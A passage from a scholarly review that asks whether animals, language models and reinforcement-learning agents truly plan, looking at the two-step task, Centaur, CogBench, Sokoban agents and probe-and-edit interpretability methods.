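Many researchers keep the division between model-based and model-free control and ask when people switch between the two. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a task in which the demands of the environment favored one or the other. But these labels can hide other explanations. Miranda and colleagues recorded from neurons in two macaques that performed a two-step task. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, and to a lesser extent in the caudate, part of the striatum, encoded the combination of reward, transition and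 choice, which the study describes as the basis of model-based decisions. But when transitions are fixed, the choice and the type of transition together determine the second-step state, so the combined signal records where a reward occurred, which a latent-state player also needs. Value signals in the caudate also flipped after rare transitions. This shows that the monkeys' knowledge of the task affected those signals, but a fixed response to a belief about which state is better would have the same effect.

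The objections are strongest against the idea that there are two systems and that a single number can measure their shares. The strict definition that Akam and colleagues kept remains just as clear, because it concerns a single step in a computation, the use of a predicted next state to choose an action.

The step also matters outside the definition, because it would get the commuter around a closed bridge. Mice with fixed transitions behaved so differently from mice with reversing transitions that it is hard to believe they used the same strategy. In the reversing task, silencing the anterior cingulate cortex affected how mice used transitions but not how they used rewards. If "model-based" covered every use of knowledge about a task, it would apply both to a mouse that predicts where the top port leads and to one that has only learned when to choose it, and we would have no term for what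 the first mouse does differently.

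## Reading planning from the behavior of artificial systems

With an artificial system, a researcher can repeat a trial exactly, reword the instructions or alter the network's activity during a decision. Early studies of language models in the two-step task instead relied on stay probabilities, as psychologists had done with people, and read the transition-outcome interaction as a sign of planning.

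A *large language model* is a network that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Its outer loop is therefore mainly word prediction, with no reward from the two-step task. Its weights stay fixed during an experiment, so it can adapt only through its *context*, the input text, which includes a record of the trials so far.

### GPT-3 and the named spaceships

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 the original task as a story about space travel. On each trial the model chose one of two spaceships, arrived at planet X or Y, and traded with one of two aliens for treasure or junk. A program added the result of each trial to the text before asking for the next choice. Binz and Schulz ran 200 sessions of 20 trials.

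After a rare transition, GPT-3 was less likely to repeat its choice of ship if the transition had led to treasure (p < 0.001) and more likely if it had led to junk (p = 0.01). Binz and Schulz took this to suggest "a deliberate model-based approach".

The wording of the choice weakens that conclusion. GPT-3 had to choose between the spaceship to planet X and the one to planet Y, so each ship was named for its usual destination. Daw and colleagues' participants saw Tibetan characters and had to learn where each one led. GPT-3 could name the planet it had just visited if it found treasure there, and the other planet if it found junk. Suppose it boarded the ship to planet Y, arrived at planet X and received treasure. Under this rule it would next choose the ship to planet X, which counts as a switch after a rewarded rare transition. The ship names make this reward-as-cue strategy available from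 the first trial, whereas an animal would need a great deal of practice to discover it.

GPT-3 might also have used the ships' names to predict where each ship would go and chosen one on that basis, which would meet the strict definition of planning. The stay probabilities would be the same either way, so a better test would use ships with meaningless names, or a ship called "the spaceship to planet X" that usually flew to Y.

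Other results in the study suggest that GPT-3's answers may have depended on the wording of the prompts. GPT-3 solved a well-known logic puzzle about four cards, then gave a wrong answer when the same cards were listed in a different order. It also did badly on a task that required using a causal structure. In one version of a story about wine casks, substance A produced both B and C. In another, B produced A, which produced C. Adding B by hand should affect C only in the second version, but GPT-3 made the same predictions for both.

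### CogBench

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) made the two-step task part of their benchmark, *CogBench*, and ran it on 35 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of Llama 2. They kept the 20-trial format and the ships named after their destinations. They measured "model-basedness" as the coefficient of the transition-outcome interaction, scaled so that a random player scores 0 and the average person scores 1.

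GPT-4 scored well above the average person. Models with more parameters scored higher (p < 0.001), while the amount of training text had no reliable effect. For five models, the researchers also added an instruction to the end of each question. Telling the model to take a step back and identify the relevant principles raised the score by about 119% on average, and telling it to reason step by step raised it by about 65%.

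A score above the human average does not necessarily mean more planning. In the earlier worked example, the planner's chance of repeating a rewarded choice was 36 percentage points higher after a common transition than after a rare one. For a player that always follows the reward-as-cue rule, the difference is 100 points. Coda-Forno and colleagues set the models' *temperature*, which controls how random their answers are, to zero, so a model could easily be more consistent than a person while planning no further ahead.

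The benchmark's description of its measure has the same weakness. It counts choices as model-based if they reflect the previous trial's second-step state and reward, but a reward-as-cue player uses exactly that information.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that models that did well on the task tended to have high model-basedness. Planning barely increases reward in the original task, so it is unlikely to explain why the better models earned more. A more general ability, such as keeping track of the record in the context, could have raised both reward and model-basedness.

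### A language model trained on human choices

Unlike the models in CogBench, *Centaur* was trained specifically for psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on 160 experiments written out in words, which include more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to improve the model's predictions of each person's choices.

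The usual measure of fit is the *negative log-likelihood*, the average of −log p over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower is better, and random guessing between two options scores 0.69. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the two-step data of Feher da Silva and Hare, whose participants had read the magic carpet story. Centaur had trained on the task only as a story about spaceships. It scored 0.51 on the carpet data, compared with 0.63 for Llama without Centaur's extra training and 0.61 for a hybrid of planning and model-free learning.

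A score of 0.51 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.60 for the option the person took, and a score of 0.61 to 0.54. The hybrid was also at a disadvantage because its parameters came from data on the spaceship story, whereas Centaur could adapt to each participant by reading their earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the two-step task by itself and fed its choices back into the text. Some sessions looked purely model-free, some purely model-based and some mixed, as people's do. This is good evidence that Centaur learned the variety in human behavior, but hardly evidence of planning. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, however people made them. If some participants applied a fixed rule to a belief about the planets, a perfect copy of their choices would still show the transition-outcome interaction.

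### The 2026 critique

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue against treating Centaur's fit as a sign of human-like thinking. The mistake, which they call the "ascription fallacy", is to credit a machine with the process that explains a behavior in people because the machine's output looks the same. The argument is sound, and it is also the reason to distinguish a planner from a latent-state player.

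Their scoring of Centaur's internal design is less convincing. They list four features that a human-like player of the two-step task should have and find only one in Centaur, the ability to hold information between the choice and the outcome. They conclude, partly because its weights are frozen during the task, that Centaur cannot learn step by step from feedback. But the recurrent networks of 2016 and 2018 learned through their activity while their weights were also frozen.

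Language models can do something similar. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 on three simple reward-learning tasks. The researchers separated the model's activity into many distinct features and found some that closely matched reward prediction errors. Changing these features affected the model's later computation of errors and action values, so the model was using them. Llama had only learned to predict the next word. Researchers would have to examine Centaur's activity, not just its design, to find out whether it does the same in the two-step task or represents where the ships go.

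Da Pelo and colleagues also ran an experiment on newer models. They gave five general-purpose models instructions for the spaceship story and a file to consult, then compared the models' answers with 300 human decisions, as many as one participant makes in a session. This table combines their results with those for the magic carpet data:

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability of the person's choice |
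|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with file | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, with file | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with file | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with file | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid of planning and model-free learning | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, rewards removed from file | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.1, rewards removed from file | 0.69 | 0.50 |

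The file gave the models information that no participant had. For each trial, it listed the planet each ship would reach, whether each alien would give treasure, and the underlying payout chances. The instructions required the models to base their choices only on this file. A model could therefore look up a winning choice without learning from earlier trials or knowing how often each ship reaches its usual planet. When the researchers removed the current trial's rewards, the performance of the two models they retested fell almost to the level of guessing.

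The size of that drop is puzzling because a participant does not know the outcome before choosing. Suppose two aliens give rewards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a person picks the better one 70% of the time. Someone predicting the person's choices from only the current trial's outcomes could improve on a score of 0.693 by less than 0.01. Knowing the reward probabilities would help more, but even someone who knew which alien was better could only lower the score to 0.61.

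The scoring method may be part of the explanation. Da Pelo and colleagues could not consistently get the models' own probabilities, so they asked each question 150 times at a temperature of zero and counted the answers. At that setting a model should nearly always give the same answer, yet every choice the person made appeared at least once among the answers, so the counts may partly reflect how the hosting service ran the models. The researchers caution that their scores are not strictly comparable with Centaur's.

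The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary models can match Centaur, and it does not test whether they plan. The low scores without rewards are not evidence against planning, because the instructions told the models to rely on a file that no longer contained what they needed. Stronger models than GPT-5.1 and the other four are now available.

The prompts differed greatly in how much of the task they left to the player:

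| Player | What the text or instructions supplied | What the player still had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| People in Daw and colleagues' study | Transitions are fixed, and each symbol leads mainly to one state | Which symbol leads where, and which options pay |
| GPT-3 and the CogBench models | Each ship's usual destination, in its name | Which aliens pay |
| Centaur | The participant's earlier choices and results | What this participant will choose next |
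| The five models with a file | Where each ship will go on this trial, and which aliens will pay | Almost nothing |

### Sokoban and the value of extra computation

Puzzles are harder to solve with a simple rule. In Sokoban, a player moves around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A push that looks harmless can make the level impossible to finish many moves later. New levels have new layouts, so a network cannot solve them by memorizing solutions.

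Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on such problems by model-free reward learning alone and judged it by three behavioral criteria. An agent that plans should solve levels unlike those it trained on, because the same search works on any layout. It should learn from limited experience, because one general procedure takes fewer examples to learn than many separate answers. It should also benefit from extra computing steps before it acts, because it can use them to look further ahead, whereas an agent with a stored response should gain little from them.

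Something other than planning could explain why the network meets each criterion. The network's *convolutional* design applies the same weights at every square of the board, so what it learns about a box in one place carries over to every other place. This alone would help it generalize and learn from fewer examples. The benefit of extra steps is more specific to planning, but a network can use extra time for things other than look-ahead.

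Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) studied this benefit directly in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*. Their network passes its input through the same recurrent block N times before it acts, so raising N adds computation without adding weights. Across 31 tasks, more passes generally improved performance. In most of the discrete tasks, such as moving boxes around a grid, performance often peaked at five passes. In simulated control tasks, the gains were large for problems that require many steps of reasoning and small for navigation.

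They also trained agents on short problems and tested them on longer ones. In one grid task, only some of the boxes started out of place during training, but all of them did in the test. The network with repeated passes generalized better than both ordinary feedforward networks and deep networks with up to five times as many weights. It learned faster on all five generalization tasks and reached a higher final level on four.

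The largest gain came on Lights Out, a puzzle played here on a 4 × 4 grid of switches. Pressing a switch also flips its neighbors, and the player has to reach a target pattern. The other networks solved almost none of these puzzles. But the order of the presses does not matter, and pressing the same switch twice has no effect. A player can therefore find the answer by solving a set of equations, without imagining a sequence of positions. The network might have used its extra passes for this kind of arithmetic.

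Ghugare and colleagues also prove that there are tasks in which an agent with more computing time can do arbitrarily better than one with less. In some of them, the limited agent matches the optimal one on every training problem but fails on longer ones. The proofs don't show that Sokoban is such a task or that the better agent has to use look-ahead.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) adds "thought actions" to the standard framework, which change the agent's internal state but not the world. In this model, thinking amounts to choosing among smaller policies that the agent's policy already contains. An agent could therefore benefit from pausing to pick the right stored policy without predicting the result of any action, which brings this kind of extra computation closer to habit.

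### Decoding a plan and editing it

Behavior alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so Bush and colleagues (2025) later examined the internal activity of a Sokoban agent trained by model-free reward learning. They decoded plans from that activity, and when they edited the plans, the agent's behavior changed.

Decoding usually relies on a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activity. Here the fact would be a future move, such as which way the agent will push a box several steps later. As with the translators of Mikulik and colleagues, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information.

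Editing a network's activity can test whether the network uses the information a probe reads from it. Suppose an agent can push a box to its target through a left or a right corridor, and the probe reads "left" before the agent moves. The researcher changes the activity so that the probe would read "right". If the agent then takes the right corridor, the edited activity was helping to control its route. If it still goes left, the probe was reading a by-product that did not control the route.

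This is much stronger evidence than a general improvement with extra steps, because it connects a particular future move to a particular pattern of activity. To establish planning in the strict sense, a researcher would also need evidence that the network chooses its route by predicting what the moves lead to. A commuter who has decided on the bridge route has that route in mind, and changing the decision would change where the commuter drives, but the decision could still have come from the rush-hour rule. It would help to see a decoded plan change, before the agent moved, because its route led to a dead end.

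Human brain data from the two-step task show how weak the evidence from a correlation can be without an edit. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's activity was better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people performing the task. Da Pelo and colleagues then asked general-purpose models to write down the expected brain activity in 14 regions for each decision. The best model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.93 with the measured activity. But the instructions included a sample set of values, and some regions are consistently more active than others, so a model could score well by repeating roughly the same profile every time. That figure is not comparable with Centaur's, which measures something else, but it shows how easily a high correlation can arise.

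### Transformers that find shortcuts

The agents in *From Memories to Maps* would pass some behavioral tests for planning, but the researchers described them differently after analyzing their activity. The agents are three-layer transformers that learned to navigate two kinds of environment, a 5 × 5 grid and a maze that branches like a tree. In each new environment, the network received a record of states, actions and rewards from exploration it had not done itself, and then had to choose actions from a given starting point. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn about the new environment only from the record.

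In the training phase, the researchers used supervised learning, showing the transformer the optimal action for each question and adjusting its weights to make that action more likely. The networks of 2016 and 2018 and the Sokoban agents, by contrast, had to discover good actions from reward. The transformer's skill is therefore not evidence that reward learning leads to planning.

In new grids, the transformer earned close to the maximum after a single reward had appeared in the record. Standard model-free learners that trained repeatedly on the same record did worse. After seeing only a roundabout path to the goal, the transformer took a shortest path in more than 60% of tests, often through squares that the record did not include. A random policy took a shortest path in 2% of tests.

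A shortcut looks like the commuter's detour, but it is easier than it appears because every grid had the same layout. Only the appearance of the squares and the position of the goal changed. If the network works out that it is in the first column and first row, and that the goal is in the fourth column and third row, it can compare the two positions and go three squares across and two down without predicting what any step leads to. The fixed layout can be stored in the weights, like the fixed transitions of the two-step task.

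The mazes varied more, because their branches differed from one environment to the next. When the starting point appeared in the record only after the last reward, the transformer did better than the model-free learner that kept a table of values. That learner passes value backward along the path that led to the reward, so it learns nothing useful about places visited only after the reward. The transformer seemed to have learned that it could get back to the reward by retracing its steps.

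The researchers concluded from the network's activity that its strategy was neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. A test that recognized only those two strategies would have misclassified it. While the transformer reads the record, it stores partly finished computations alongside its memories of individual steps, then retrieves those computations when it has to choose. It therefore does in advance some of the work that a planner does at the moment of choice, much as a successor representation prepares its predictions in advance.

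### What each kind of evidence can establish

The cases so far used three kinds of evidence, which answer different questions about a system:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A behavioral signature, such as the transition-outcome interaction | Choices depend on where rewards occurred, not only on which action came before them | Named ships, imitation of people or a fixed rule can produce the same signature |
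| Good performance after a change that a stored rule could not handle | The system works out new answers instead of recalling old ones | A rule that the researchers overlooked may still work, as in the grid |
| Decoding with intervention | The activity contains a particular fact, and the choice depends on it | The fact may be a decision already made, or a belief about reward, instead of a predicted result |

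The second kind depends on how well the researcher understands the task. Fixed rules that work in the ordinary two-step task fail when the transitions are reversed, as they did in mice. In a task with many possible rules, it is harder to be sure that none still works after the change. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a planner may not notice the change or may need time to learn the new arrangement.

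Decoding with intervention has a practical limit as well as a logical one, because it requires access to the network's activity. Researchers had that access to the Sokoban agents, the navigating transformer and Llama. Da Pelo and colleagues could not even get reliable probabilities for several of the commercial models they tested. When outsiders can use a model only through a company's service, the best available evidence usually comes from carefully changing the task.

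When researchers have access to a network's activity, they can combine an edit to it with a change to the task. A network trained on transitions that reverse without a signal should track both p, the probability that *a* is the better state, and q, the probability that A mainly leads there. Suppose both are 0.9, so the network chooses A. Researchers could then edit its activity to lower q to 0.1 without changing p. A network that applies a fixed rule to p would keep choosing A, while one that uses its estimate of where the actions lead would switch to B.

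A network that memorized an answer for each combination of transitions and rewards would also change its behavior after an edit, so the edit should create a combination that the researcher left out of training.
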